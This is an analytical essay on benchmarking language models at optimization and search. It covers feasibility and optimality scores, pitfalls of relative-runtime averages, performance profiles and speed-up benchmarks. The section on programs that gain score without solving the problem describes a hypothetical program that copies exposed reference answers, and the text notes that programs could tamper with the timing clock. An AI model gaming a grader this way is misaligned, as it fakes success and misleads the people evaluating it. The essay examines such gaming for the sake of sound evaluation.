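| GPT-5.2 | 64.0 | 93.8 | 21.0 | 60.0 |
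| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 96.0 | 21.5 | 47.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.5 | 94.0 | 12.5 | 47.5 |
| o4-mini | 50.5 | 89.0 | 8.5 | 44.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 44.5 | 94.8 | 8.5 | 42.2 |

In the second column, which Tso and colleagues label "optimality", GPT-5.2-pro's 95.2% means that its feasible answers achieved on average 95.2% of the best possible result. The label could be misread as the share of feasible answers that were optimal, but about 47% of them were within 0.1% of the optimum.

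The ranking depends on the measure. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest quality among feasible answers, ahead of GPT-5.2, but when infeasible answers count as zero, it scores 47 to GPT-5.2's 60. Part of the difference comes from 13 tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 returned no readable answer. Most such failures in the study happened because a model used up its output limit while reasoning. Leaving out the unreadable answers would raise Claude Opus 4.6 only to about 50. The two models are nearly level in how often their answers are within 0.1% of the optimum, at 21.5% and 21.0%.

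The paper's main conclusion is that feasibility, not optimality, is the primary bottleneck. This is only partly true at a tolerance of 0.1%. GPT-5.2 broke a constraint or gave no usable answer on 36% of tasks, and on another 43% its answer was feasible but not close enough to the optimum. For GPT-5.2-pro, the two shares were almost equal. The conclusion is much better supported at a tolerance of 5%. Averaged over the six models, 53.9% of answers were feasible and 38.1% were within 5% of the optimum, so most feasible answers were also reasonably good.

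Some of the infeasible answers may reflect unclear instructions. In project planning, the checker flagged an activity as too short in nearly every task, for all six models. Tso and colleagues conclude that the models misunderstand durations. The models and the checker may instead count periods differently, since an activity that takes two periods and starts in period 3 could finish "in" period 4 or "at" period 5. In bin packing, the most common error was naming a bin that doesn't exist, such as "b2-1". If "b2" is a type of bin, a model might have used "b2-1" for the first bin of that type. Comparing a few rejected answers with their prompts would show whether either explanation is right.

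### No optimal answers in facility location

In facility location problems, a company chooses which centres to open and which customers each one serves. The six models gave 120 answers, of which 102 were feasible, more than in any other area, but none was within 0.1% of the optimum. The median gap was 9.4%, and the smallest was 0.8%.

Tso and colleagues think the models relied on rules of thumb, such as opening cheap centres and assigning customers to nearby ones. These rules usually give a valid plan, but finding the cheapest one means weighing each centre's opening cost against its capacity and running costs.

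Their description of the benchmark suggests another explanation. The printed prompt requires that exactly one centre serve each customer, and the checker tests this. But the formal model that they print for this area, as an example of what Gurobi solved, lets several centres share a customer's demand. Gurobi's optimum may therefore be cheaper than anything the prompt allows. In that case the reference is only a lower bound, and even a perfect answer would have a positive gap. (The mismatch is different from the one in Apple's Blocks World puzzle, where the prompt asked for more than the checker tested.)

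Suppose three customers need 60 units each and every centre can supply 90. Two centres are enough if they can share a customer, but otherwise each can serve only one customer and the company needs three. If the centres all cost the same to open and opening them is nearly the whole cost, the best plan that obeys the prompt has a gap of about 50% from the two-centre reference value. In a larger instance, needing 11 centres instead of 10 would produce a gap of about 10%.

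Letting warehouses share a customer's demand makes a difference only when capacity is tight. Carnegie Mellon University's *CO-Bench* page lists one version of the problem with capacity limits, where sharing is allowed, and one without, where each customer has a single warehouse. Without limits, sharing saves nothing, because each customer can get everything from the cheapest open warehouse within reach. The centre shown in the ConstraintBench prompt can supply 500 units, and the two customers shown with it need 70 and 60. If the full instances have that much spare capacity, the mismatch would be harmless in many of them, and the models' plans really were too expensive.

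The vehicle-routing results also suggest a real weakness in the models. None of the 50 feasible answers was within 0.1% of the optimum, and the median gap was 9.9%, even though the paper's description of that area contains no similar mismatch. It is suspicious, however, that GPT-5.2-pro found no optimum for facility location, since it produced a feasible plan for all 20 of those tasks and was optimal on 90% of the production-planning tasks. Poor choices by the models probably explain much of the typical 9.4% gap. The lack of optimal answers is weaker evidence against the models, because an optimal answer may have been impossible on some instances.

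Checking the reference solutions could settle this. If no customer in a reference solution has more than one centre, that solution meets the prompt's constraints, and its cost is the true optimum even though Gurobi could split the demand. For any instance where centres do share a customer, the researchers could forbid sharing, run Gurobi again and recalculate the gaps for the existing answers. If the gaps stay near 9%, the models' plans did cost more than the optimum, but if many shrink to zero, the original reference was wrong.

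## Relative runtime: the comparison with a reference algorithm

Two programs can return the same optimal route even though one needs a second and the other an hour. When a language model answers with a program, SearchBench therefore also compares its running time with that of the benchmark's own A* solver. Let $t_i$ be the time that the model's program takes on instance $i$, and $t_i^*$ the time that the reference takes. The relative runtime on that instance is $t_i/t_i^*$. SearchBench averages it over the set $S$ of instances for which the program returned a correct answer:

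$$R = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{t_i}{t_i^*}.$$

By this measure, GPT-4's plain Python programs took 900 times as long as the reference. The programs it wrote after seeing four A* examples took 213 times as long, which Borazjanizadeh and colleagues take as a sign that GPT-4's heuristics were still less efficient than their own. The first version of their study plots running times next to the rates of correct answers, and the second moves the analysis to an appendix. The appendix is a better place for it, because this average is weak evidence of how fast a model's code runs.

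### Which runs count

The two figures cover different instances. GPT-4's plain Python solved about 130 of the 1,107 instances, and the published rates for each problem type imply that about 86% of those were route-finding problems. With A* examples it solved roughly 185, of which only about 5% were route-finding problems. The drop from 900 to 213 is therefore mostly a comparison between programs that find routes and programs that do other tasks, such as picking coins or sliding tiles.

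This difference alone could explain the whole drop. Suppose that GPT-4's route-finding programs always took 1,020 times as long as the reference, and its other programs always took 170 times as long, whichever prompt it received. The averages would be

$$0.86 \times 1020 + 0.14 \times 170 \approx 901, \qquad 0.05 \times 1020 + 0.95 \times 170 \approx 213.$$

These match the published figures almost exactly, although the A* examples made no program faster. The real programs surely varied more than this, but the two averages don't show whether the programs got faster or GPT-4 solved a different set of problems.

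Relative runtime also compares programs that do different tasks. The A* solver has to find an optimal answer and rule out any better one, while the model's program only has to find a correct one. On the traffic problem, only about a quarter of GPT-4's correct plain Python answers were optimal, so most of the timed runs did only the easier task.

The five-coin problem from earlier shows how much less work it can take to find a suboptimal answer. With the admissible heuristic, A* has to extend at least seven partial answers, including the empty list, before it can return an answer with a tax of 4. With the heuristic that overestimated the tax, it extends only two before returning [8, 4], which has a higher tax. The second program would score better on SearchBench's measure because it is faster. Counting only optimal answers would be fairer, though a program that happens to find the optimum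 without ruling out better answers still does less work than the reference.

Finally, the average omits runs that the grader stopped at the time limit, which ranged from 2,200 to 3,200 seconds in SearchBench. Statisticians call such runs censored, because their durations are known only to exceed the limit. A stopped run returns no answer, so it isn't in $S$, and a program can improve its average by getting slower. For example, a program that takes 2,000 seconds on an instance the reference solves in one second adds 2,000 to the sum. If it needed 4,000 seconds, the grader would stop it, and the average would probably fall.

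Other benchmarks have made a different mistake with censored runs. *How Efficient is LLM-Generated Code?* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) criticises earlier studies for recording the time limit as the true running time. A program stuck in an infinite loop then gets a finite time, which may even look reasonable.

### How one run can set the average

SearchBench's reference times run from 0.018 seconds to 599 seconds, with a median of 0.068. The largest ratio that a program can get without hitting the time limit therefore depends heavily on the instance:

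| Instance | Reference time | Largest ratio, limit of 2,200 s | Largest ratio, limit of 3,200 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest for the reference | 0.018 s | 122,000 | 178,000 |
| Median | 0.068 s | 32,000 | 47,000 |
| Slowest for the reference | 599 s | 3.7 | 5.3 |

A program that takes 1,620 seconds on the fastest instance has a ratio of 90,000. That run alone adds 900 to an average over 100 instances. On the slowest instance, a program either finishes with a ratio of about 5 or less or is left out of the average, so a model that solved only the slowest instances would look very efficient.

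Each of GPT-4's published averages could be the result of a single long run. An average of 900 over 130 instances means that the ratios add up to about 117,000, and one 35-minute run on the fastest instance would account for nearly all of that. For the A* programs, a 12-minute run would be enough. Nothing suggests that this happened, but a median or a list of the individual times would rule it out.

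### What the clock measures

A measured running time can include Python's startup as well as the search. Startup takes roughly 0.02 seconds on an ordinary computer, about as long as the whole reference run on SearchBench's fastest instance. If the grader starts Python afresh for the model's program but times the reference in a session that is already running, the ratio on that instance is about 1 before the model's search begins. On the 599-second instance, the same delay is negligible.

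For this reason, Qiu and colleagues kept only 142 of HumanEval's 164 short programming tasks in their benchmark. The other 22 needed the same tiny amount of work whatever the input, so their running times mostly reflected fluctuations in the hardware.

The ratio also depends on the computers used. Borazjanizadeh and colleagues report using the same 96-processor machine for the models' programs and the A* solver, so their own comparison is sound in this respect. But the dataset also stores the reference times, and someone who ran models' programs on a computer twice as fast and compared them with those times would halve every ratio. Rerunning the A* solver on the new computer avoids this problem, and the dataset includes the inputs the solver needs.

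Build and runtime settings can affect a program's speed as much as its code does. In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran one unchanged version of GROMACS, a program that simulates molecules, with different settings. Its speed ranged from 0.29 to 2.12 times that of the starting version, a sevenfold difference. If a grader compiles the reference with one set of options and the model's program with another, the relative runtime will partly reflect the difference in options.

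The programming language also affects the comparison. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes EffiBench-X, which compared models' code with fast solutions by human experts in six languages. The models' code was slower, and the gap was larger in Java, C++ and Go than in Python, Ruby and JavaScript. A relative runtime measured only in Python may not hold for other languages.

Repeating the measurement reduces noise. A first run is often slower because the computer has not yet loaded the program and its data into fast memory, so *FasterPy* (2025), a system for speeding up Python code, runs each test four times and ignores the first. Qiu and colleagues combine repeated times with the Hodges–Lehmann estimator, which is the median of the averages of all pairs of measurements, including each measurement paired with itself. If three runs take 1.0, 1.1 and 9.0 seconds, these averages are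 1.0, 1.05, 1.1, 5.0, 5.05 and 9.0. Their median is 3.05 seconds, only a little closer to the typical time of about one second than the ordinary average of 3.7. With more runs, one or two outliers have little effect on the estimate, but three runs are too few for the method to help much.

Noise can also cause wrong verdicts. GSO is a benchmark in which models speed up existing Python software. Each of its 102 tasks comes with an expert's solution. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which repackages many benchmarks in a common format, reports that 13 of those solutions failed the benchmark's own speed test because their advantage was not consistent from run to run. A model that reproduced the expert's code on those tasks could therefore fail too.

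A useful test is to time the reference against itself, which should give a ratio of 1. Liu and colleagues ran the unmodified programs for all 32 of their tasks through the grader and measured speeds between 0.923 and 1.017 times the baseline, with a median of 0.999. A gain of 2% on one task would therefore mean little, but timing noise can't explain a program that runs twice as fast.

Results also vary because the model may write a different program each time. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), which tests models on small, heavily used routines, measured how much the speedup varied between repeated attempts. The reported spread implies that two attempts by OSS-120B typically differ by a factor of about 1.8, and two by Qwen3.8-27B by a factor of about 4.7. Timing one program more carefully doesn't reduce this variation, so the grader has to ask the model for several programs.

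### A slow reference flatters the model

The reference time depends on how well the reference solution is written. Many of the standard solutions supplied with programming benchmarks are slow because they only needed to be correct. Qiu and colleagues had an expert write faster solutions and harder test inputs for HumanEval. Under the new tests, 34 of the original solutions exceeded the time limit and 11 were wrong. To check whether a list contains three distinct elements that add up to zero, the solution in an improved version of HumanEval tries every triple. The number of steps this takes is proportional to the cube of the list's length, compared with the square for the expert's solution. On a list of 1,000 numbers, the expert's solution could be several hundred times faster. A model that wrote the cubic version would have a relative runtime of 1 against the old reference but look very slow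 against the new one.

In a 2024 evaluation, 83.1% of GPT-4's programs were correct, but the model scored 0.454 for efficiency, on a scale where 1 means as fast as the expert's solutions.

SearchBench's A* solver is guaranteed to find an optimal answer, but not to find it quickly. A heuristic that estimates zero for every state is also admissible and consistent, so A* would still find an optimal answer with it, usually after much more searching. Replacing a strong heuristic with a weak one would therefore leave every optimality grade unchanged but make every model's relative runtime look better. Borazjanizadeh and colleagues call their solver fast, and it solves half the instances in under a tenth of a second. A better heuristic might make it much faster on the instances where it needs minutes.

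### Seven summaries of the same times

How a benchmark combines the ratios matters as much as how it measures them. In the invented data below, the reference and two programs, P and Q, each try five instances with a limit of 1,000 seconds. Every completed run returns an optimal answer. P makes an unlucky early choice on the first instance and recovers slowly. Q is quick on easy instances but does not finish the last one.

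| Instance | Reference | P | Q | P's ratio | Q's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 s | 20 s | 0.04 s | 1,000 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.1 s | 1 s | 0.3 s | 10 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 s | 5 s | 4 s | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 s | 20 s | 200 s | 2 | 20 |
| 5 | 100 s | 150 s | Stopped at 1,000 s | 1.5 | More than 10 |

Different summaries disagree about which program is better:

| Summary | P | Q | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
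| Mean ratio, successes only (SearchBench) | 204 | 7.3 | Q |
| Mean ratio on the four instances that both solved | 254 | 7.3 | Q |
| Median ratio | 5 | 4 | Q |
| Geometric mean of the ratios | 10.8 | More than 5.4 | Unknown |
| Ratio of total times | 1.8 | More than 10.8 | P |
| Average time, with a failure counted as 10,000 s | 39 s | 2,041 s | P |
| Qiu and colleagues' efficiency score | 0.98 | 0.76 | P |

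SearchBench's average makes P look 28 times worse than Q, almost entirely because of the 20 seconds on the first instance. Comparing the programs only on instances that both solved, as *HPCAgent-Bench* does with models, discards the fifth instance, where P succeeded and Q failed. Dolan and Moré point out in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* that dropping such instances biases a comparison against the most reliable solvers.

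The median ratio is the middle value, so one extreme run can't move it far. It can also be computed when some runs are censored. For example, Q's ratio on the fifth instance is known only to be at least 10, but the median is 4 whatever the true value is. But the median doesn't reflect how bad the worst runs are.

The geometric mean multiplies the $n$ ratios and takes the $n$th root:

$$G = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{t_i}{t_i^*}\right)^{1/n}.$$

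When runtime ratios are averaged with the geometric mean, being ten times slower on one instance and ten times faster on another cancel out. The two ratios are 10 and 0.1, and their geometric mean is 1 whichever program is the reference. Their arithmetic mean is 5.05, and it stays 5.05 when the two programs swap roles, so each program appears to be about five times slower than the other.

The geometric mean doesn't solve the problem of censored runs, however. Q's geometric mean is 5.4 if the stopped run was about to finish at 1,000 seconds. It equals P's if the run needed 31,250 seconds, or nearly nine hours, and has no finite value if the program was in an infinite loop, so the data don't show which program has the lower geometric mean.

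The ratio of total times is the sum of a program's times divided by the sum of the reference's. It matches what a user would experience when running the whole set, but the longest runs dominate it. SearchBench's reference runs average 17.4 seconds, so together they take about 19,200 seconds. The faster half take less than 38 seconds of that, or about 0.2%.

The penalised average runtime does not require a reference algorithm. It is the average of a program's runtimes, with each failure counted as a multiple of the time limit, often ten times. This prevents a program from gaining by timing out, but somebody has to choose the penalty. Suppose the limit is 1,000 seconds. One program solves all five instances in 900 seconds each, and another solves four in one second each and fails on the fifth. If a failure counts as twice the limit, the averages are 900 and 401 seconds, so the second program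 ranks higher. If it counts as ten times the limit, the second program's average rises to 2,001 seconds and the first ranks higher. Dolan and Moré object to penalties because the choice is subjective, though in practice the choice depends on how serious a failure is for the user.

Qiu and colleagues chose a score that doesn't depend on a censored run's true duration. If $T$ is the time limit, a correct program's score on one instance is

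$$f = \frac{\max(0,\, T - t)}{T - t^*}.$$

The score is 1 for a program as fast as the reference and 0 for one that reaches the time limit, whether it would have finished a second later or never. The full version uses the slowest test at each input size and gives larger inputs their own weights, while the table treats each instance as a separate size with equal weight. Slowness on easy instances hardly affects the score. P takes 20 seconds on the first instance, 1,000 times as long as the reference, but still scores 0.98 there because the limit is 1,000 seconds. Whether this is a fault depends on whether a 20-second wait matters. Setting the limit closer to the reference time for each problem makes the score more sensitive.

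### Performance profiles and solved-by-time curves

A single number has to trade speed against reliability in some fixed way. A performance profile, which Dolan and Moré introduced in 2002, shows both. For each problem $p$ and solver $s$, they divide the solver's time by the best time of any solver in the comparison:

$$r_{p,s} = \frac{t_{p,s}}{\min_{s'} t_{p,s'}}.$$

The profile $\rho_s(\tau)$ is the share of all problems on which this ratio is at most $\tau$. At $\tau = 1$ it gives the share on which the solver was fastest or tied for fastest. For very large $\tau$ it gives the share that the solver solved at all. A failure never counts as within any factor of the best, so there is no need to discard it or invent a penalty. One problem can change the profile by at most $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of problems, so a single ratio of 90,000 can't dominate it.

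In one of Dolan and Moré's tests, the solver LOQO was the fastest on about 61% of the problems. SNOPT was fastest less often but solved over 90% of them, so it was the better choice for users who needed an answer to nearly every problem. *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (2026) still ranks performance profiles among the most widely used tools in continuous optimisation.

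Profiles have a known weakness when there are more than two solvers. The table gives the profiles of P and Q at four values of $\tau$, first with the reference in the comparison and then without it:

| Within a factor of | P, with reference | Q, with reference | P, without | Q, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 40% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 80% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
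| 1,000 | 100% | 80% | 100% | 80% |

At a factor of 4, Q is ahead when the reference is included and P is ahead when it isn't, although neither program's times have changed. On the second instance, P takes ten times as long as the reference but only 3.3 times as long as Q. On the third, it takes five times as long as the reference but only 1.25 times as long as Q. Both instances therefore count for P only when the reference is left out, because only then is P within a factor of 4 of the fastest time.

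Removing one solver from a performance profile can reverse the order of two others. *Nested Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software* (Hekmati and Mirhajianmoghadam, 2018) credits this observation to Gould and Scott, whose example has five problems and three solvers. With all three included, solver B is within a factor of 2 of the best on two problems and solver C on three. Without solver A, which is the fastest on four of the five, B is within a factor of 2 on all five and C still on three. The paper proposes removing the best solver repeatedly, recalculating the profiles and averaging them. A simpler way to compare two language models is to draw a separate profile for that pair, because a profile that includes the reference algorithm shows how close each model comes to it, but not which of the two is faster.

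Another option, which needs no reference algorithm, is to plot how many instances each program has solved by time $t$, up to the limit. Here Q has solved two instances after half a second and P none. Q leads by three to two after five seconds, but P leads by four to three after 20 seconds and by five to four at the limit. A stopped run counts as unsolved throughout, with no assumption about how long it would have taken to finish. Readers can look up the result for whatever waiting time they find acceptable. However, because the curve uses actual seconds, it changes with the hardware, and a mix of very easy and very hard instances can give it a misleading shape.

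### Counting states and measuring growth

Counting the states a search extends also avoids the problems of measuring clock time. The count is the same on every computer and in every programming language, and it doesn't include start-up time. In the five-coin example, the search extended two states with the inflated heuristic and at least seven with the admissible one.

The number of states doesn't measure how long each state takes. A heuristic that halves the number of states but takes ten times as long to calculate improves the count but makes the program slower. The count is also useful only for comparing programs that search in a similar way. A program that passes the coins to a solver, or fills in a table of reachable totals, may have no comparable states to count. The grader would also have to insert a counter into code that a language model wrote, which is harder than timing it.

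For large problems, the growth in running time matters more than the time on any one instance. Suppose the reference's time doubles with each additional coin. One program always takes 100 times as long as the reference. A second takes only twice as long at ten coins, but its time triples with each additional coin, so the ratio of its time to the reference's grows by half with each coin. The second program is much faster than the first at ten coins and slightly slower at 20. At 36, it takes about 76,000 times as long as the reference. An average over all sizes would hide this growth, and a time limit would remove the large instances that reveal it.

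Plotting the logarithm of the ratio against instance size shows whether the program's runtime grows faster than the reference's. The line is flat if both grow at the same rate, even if the program is always slower, and it rises if the program's runtime grows faster. SearchBench's difficulty scores aren't comparable between problem types, so each plot would have to cover a single type. The A* solver's runtime grows exponentially with difficulty for most types, so even a small difference in growth rate would soon matter.

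Qiu and colleagues test how a program's runtime grows by giving it inputs of increasing size under the same time limit. For Fibonacci numbers, where each number is the sum of the previous two, the obvious recursive program repeats so much work that it finishes in time only on the smallest inputs. A program that remembers earlier results can handle larger inputs, and one that uses a doubling formula can handle the largest. The benchmark *AlgoBench* (2026) sets a target growth rate and reports the share of programs that are correct and meet it. Some programs by recent models passed its tests but missed the target.

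### Current benchmarks of speed

In many newer benchmarks, a model is given a working program and has to make it faster. The usual measure is speedup, the reference time divided by the new time, which is the reciprocal of relative runtime.

AlgoTune is the closest of these to SearchBench. It has 154 tasks in areas such as mathematics, cryptography and graph algorithms. According to *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, the grader uses 100 instances, with ten timing repetitions for each, and allows up to eight processors and 16 gigabytes of memory. It interleaves the timings of the two programs, so that a temporary slowdown of the computer is likely to affect both.

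AlgoTune combines speedups with the harmonic mean. If $s_i = t_i^*/t_i$ is the speedup on task $i$, then

$$H = \frac{n}{\sum_i 1/s_i} = \frac{n}{\sum_i t_i/t_i^*}.$$

The harmonic mean of the speedups is 1 divided by the mean relative runtime, so AlgoTune's average is essentially the reciprocal of SearchBench's. The harmonic mean works much better for speedups. If a model makes one program 100 times faster and leaves nine unchanged, the ordinary mean speedup is 10.9, the geometric mean is 1.58 and the harmonic mean is 1.11. The harmonic mean keeps one large speedup from dominating the score, but one very slow program can still lower the score sharply, as it can in SearchBench.

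Liu and colleagues published some of the latest results in November 2026. Accelerate Bench has 32 scientific programs, and a model has eight hours to speed up each one using software that lets it edit and run code. If $B$ is the running time of the original program and $T$ that of the new one, a correct program scores

$$r = \max\left(0,\, 1 - \frac{T}{B}\right).$$

This is the share of the original time that the model saved. An incorrect program scores 0, as does one that is no faster. These are the results for six of the 16 models:

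| Model | Average time saved | Geometric mean speedup | At least twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.4% | 3.83 | 71.9% of tasks |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.4% | 3.94 | 68.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.2% | 2.42 | 50.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 42.5% | 2.47 | 40.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 37.9% | 1.92 | 25.0% |
| Hy3 | 25.5% | 1.76 | 28.1% |

The models' ranking again depends on the measure. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest geometric mean but comes second on time saved. The provider's safety system stopped three of its runs, which count as failures. Without them, it saved 65.6% of the time on average, and its geometric mean would be about 4.5. Very large speedups also add little to the time-saved score. Going from twice to four times as fast adds 25 points on a task, while going from ten to 100 times as fast adds only nine. Each doubling of speed on a task raises the geometric mean by the same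 factor.

When computing the geometric mean, Liu and colleagues count a failure as a speedup of 1, as if the model had left the program unchanged. This is reasonable when the user still has the original program, but it wouldn't work for SearchBench, where the model writes its program from scratch and a failure leaves the user without an answer.

These models no longer differ much in correctness. Each was correct on at least 26 of the 32 tasks, and GPT-6.1 Terra was correct on all of them but saved less time than Kimi K3, which was correct on 28. Small differences in time saved are unreliable. Grading the same programs again moved a model's average by about 1.5 points, and repeated attempts by two of the models had standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5's 18-point lead over GPT-6.1 Sol is much larger than this variation, but the two-point gap between GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6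 Astra (which saved 47.2%) is not.

Liu and colleagues recalculated the scores with a stronger reference, the original programs with the same code but better settings, and each model lost only 0.5 to 2.4 points. Correcting poor settings in the originals therefore cannot explain most of the measured gains. All these figures assume that the programs did the work in the recorded time and did not tamper with the clock.

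### Running faster than the reference

A correct program can run faster than the reference, so a relative runtime below 1 doesn't indicate an error, whereas a cost below a proved optimum does. One of the main results reported in *PerfCodeBench* (2026), which has 1,854 tasks in six languages, is how often a model's program matches or beats the reference.

Real lower limits on running time are rare. For many hard problems, researchers could only derive one by assuming the exponential time hypothesis, which OpenAI has since refuted. In its exact form, the hypothesis put the time for 3-SAT at no less than about $2^{cn}$ steps on the hardest formulas with $n$ variables, for some constant $c > 0$. OpenAI's algorithm takes

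$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, where $m$ is the number of clauses, the short conditions that make up the formula. The $O$ hides constant factors. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of $n$, which contradicts the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second refutation, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model found on 16 October without human input.

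The ratio of the exponent to $n$ falls extremely slowly. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, this ratio would be $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, which is 1 at 65,536 variables and falls to one half only at $2^{256}$, a number with 78 digits. The actual algorithm needs far larger inputs because, as Szeider found, it searches exhaustively on inputs of up to $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

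The lower limits that depended on the hypothesis have lost their support, but as Fortnow noted on the blog Computational Complexity, refuting the hypothesis doesn't refute them. One example concerns finding a group of $k$ mutual friends among $n$ people. Trying every group takes roughly $n^k$ steps, and the hypothesis implied that no algorithm could do fundamentally better as $k$ grows. Someone may still prove this limit another way or find a faster algorithm.

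None of this changes the times in a benchmark. Even if the hypothesis had been true, it would have described how the time for the hardest inputs grows as they become very large. It would not have given a minimum number of seconds for choosing from 36 coins, and a model's program could still have run faster than SearchBench's A* solver on any instance.

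## Programs that gain speed or score without solving the problem

A program may finish sooner than the reference algorithm because it searches better, or because it skips part of the work. Suppose a grader tests three programs on the five coins from earlier (3, 4, 5, 7 and 8, with taxes of 1, 2, 1, 3 and 5) and a target of 12. All three quickly return [5, 7], which is optimal, but they get there in different ways:

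- The greedy program keeps picking the permitted coin with the lowest tax per unit of value that still fits. This is a heuristic in the everyday sense, a rule of thumb that often works but guarantees nothing. If it gets stuck, the program reports that it found no answer.
- The pruning program tries every combination except those with the 8. It rests on a mistaken assumption that a coin with such a high tax can't be part of a best answer.
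- The copying program doesn't search at all. The grader left the reference answers where programs can read them, and this one returns what it finds there.

The grade for a target of 12 is the same for all three, but other targets separate them:

| Program | Target 12 | Target 10 | Target 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | [5, 7], optimal | Reports that it found no answer | Reports that it found no answer |
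| Pruning | [5, 7], optimal | [3, 7], optimal | Wrongly reports that no solution exists |
| Copying | [5, 7], optimal | [3, 7], optimal | [8, 4, 5], optimal |

The copying program has the best results, and it would do equally well on any new instance whose reference answer it could read. Testing more instances therefore exposes the legitimate heuristic and the mistaken shortcut, but not the copying program.

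### Asking for a faster solver

Wang and colleagues compared solvers in plain Python, OR-Tools and MiniZinc. They also tested whether language models write better solvers when the prompt asks for speed. The basic prompt asked only for a correct solver, while the speed prompt also asked for a fast one and suggested standard techniques such as pruning, tighter bounds and extra constraints. The main results cover 2,565 of the 4,577 instances because the researchers excluded those their reference solver couldn't settle within the 256-second limit.

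They also report fidelity, the share of returned answers (those in the required format) that pass the checker:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{returned answers}}.$$

All figures in the table are percentages:

| Model | Form of solver | Correct, basic prompt | Correct, speed prompt | Fidelity, basic prompt | Fidelity, speed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Plain Python | 29.1 | 29.5 | 60.9 | 51.9 |
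| | OR-Tools | 43.9 | 36.5 | 83.9 | 67.8 |
| | MiniZinc | 30.0 | 26.9 | 88.8 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Plain Python | 63.4 | 63.0 | 81.2 | 80.7 |
| | OR-Tools | 70.2 | 71.1 | 89.3 | 88.7 |
| | MiniZinc | 52.2 | 54.1 | 92.4 | 90.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plain Python | 60.6 | 64.0 | 85.6 | 84.1 |
| | OR-Tools | 71.6 | 72.2 | 87.8 | 88.7 |
| | MiniZinc | 54.4 | 50.8 | 92.5 | 89.1 |

The speed prompt produced median speed-ups of only 1.03 to 1.12 times. In plain Python and OR-Tools, between 40% and 63% of the instances that both versions solved ran slower.

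For GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the changes in correctness were small and included both gains and losses. Gemini's gain of 0.6 points with OR-Tools becomes a loss of 0.6 points if every problem type counts equally. Each figure is also based on a single program per problem type, so a few lucky or unlucky programs could explain changes of this size.

DeepSeek-V3.2's results are more worrying. Under the speed prompt, its OR-Tools programs returned answers on slightly more instances (53.8%, up from 52.3%), but the share of instances with a wrong answer doubled from 8.4% to 17.3%. Its plain Python programs returned answers on an extra 9% of instances, and almost all of the additional answers were wrong. Someone who checked only how often the programs returned an answer would have concluded that they had improved.

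Fidelity helps a person decide whether to rely on an answer, but it doesn't measure how many problems a program can solve. A program that solved one easy instance and returned no answer on the others would have a fidelity of 100%. GPT-5.3-Codex's MiniZinc models have the highest fidelity of its three forms, yet they returned an answer on only 56.5% of instances, against 78.6% for OR-Tools.

Plain Python has the lowest fidelity for all three language models because nothing checks the answer before the program returns it. OR-Tools returns only answers that satisfy the constraints it received, so a wrong answer usually means the language model wrote the wrong constraints. Wang and colleagues traced 750 rejected OR-Tools answers from 12 problem types to their likely causes. They attribute 38% to constraints the model left out and 36% to unclear output formats. In a kidney-exchange problem, for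 example, all three language models marked an unmatched patient–donor pair by listing it as its own successor, which the reference model doesn't allow. Such an answer may be right apart from its notation, so fidelity partly measures how clear the prompt is.

### How the shortcuts fail

Wang and colleagues compared the programs from the two prompts line by line and found several recurring faults, which they call the heuristic trap. One is replacing a complete search with a local one, which keeps making small improvements to a single candidate and can get stuck. In the anti-magic square problem, the player fills a grid so that the sums of its lines are different, consecutive numbers. Under the basic prompt, GPT-5.3-Codex's program tried every arrangement of small grids and used random swaps for larger ones. Under the speed prompt, it dropped the exhaustive search and aimed most swaps at lines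 with bad sums. Its share of correct answers fell from 82.6% to 8.7%.

Another fault is adding a bound that nobody has proved. One bus-scheduling problem asks for the fewest shifts that cover all the work, and its data include a lower bound on that number. GPT-5.3-Codex's faster version searched only for schedules with exactly that many shifts, and the share of correct answers fell from 75% to 8.3%. In the five-coin example, the same shortcut would require a tax of exactly 3, the lower bound, and find no solution, although a tax of 4 is possible.

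The diagnosis is less convincing for a printing problem, where correctness fell from 100% to 43%. Wang and colleagues blame a rule that a template may print no more copies of an item than the item's demand plus the total surplus. But if the printer has to meet every demand, this limit is valid, because no item can receive more than the whole surplus. The fault may lie elsewhere in the rewritten program, which also replaced the solver's minimisation with a series of separate searches.

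Extra constraints can make results worse even when they are correct. For a puzzle about joining pairs of cells with paths, GPT-5.3-Codex's MiniZinc model grew from 40 lines to 156. Most of the additions were meant to help the solver rule out bad paths sooner, but they made the model too large to load in time on four of the six instances, and correctness fell from 100% to zero. Among GPT-5.3-Codex's MiniZinc models with similar additions, 23% of problem types improved by at least five points and 18% got worse by at least that much.

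A heuristic is much safer when the program can check its result. One problem asks for a route by which a chess knight visits every square once and returns to its start. GPT-5.3-Codex's program used an old rule of thumb to find such a route, then constrained OR-Tools to follow it. Any such route is a valid answer, so this constraint still leaves a correct solution. The share of correct answers rose from 6.7% to 56.7%.

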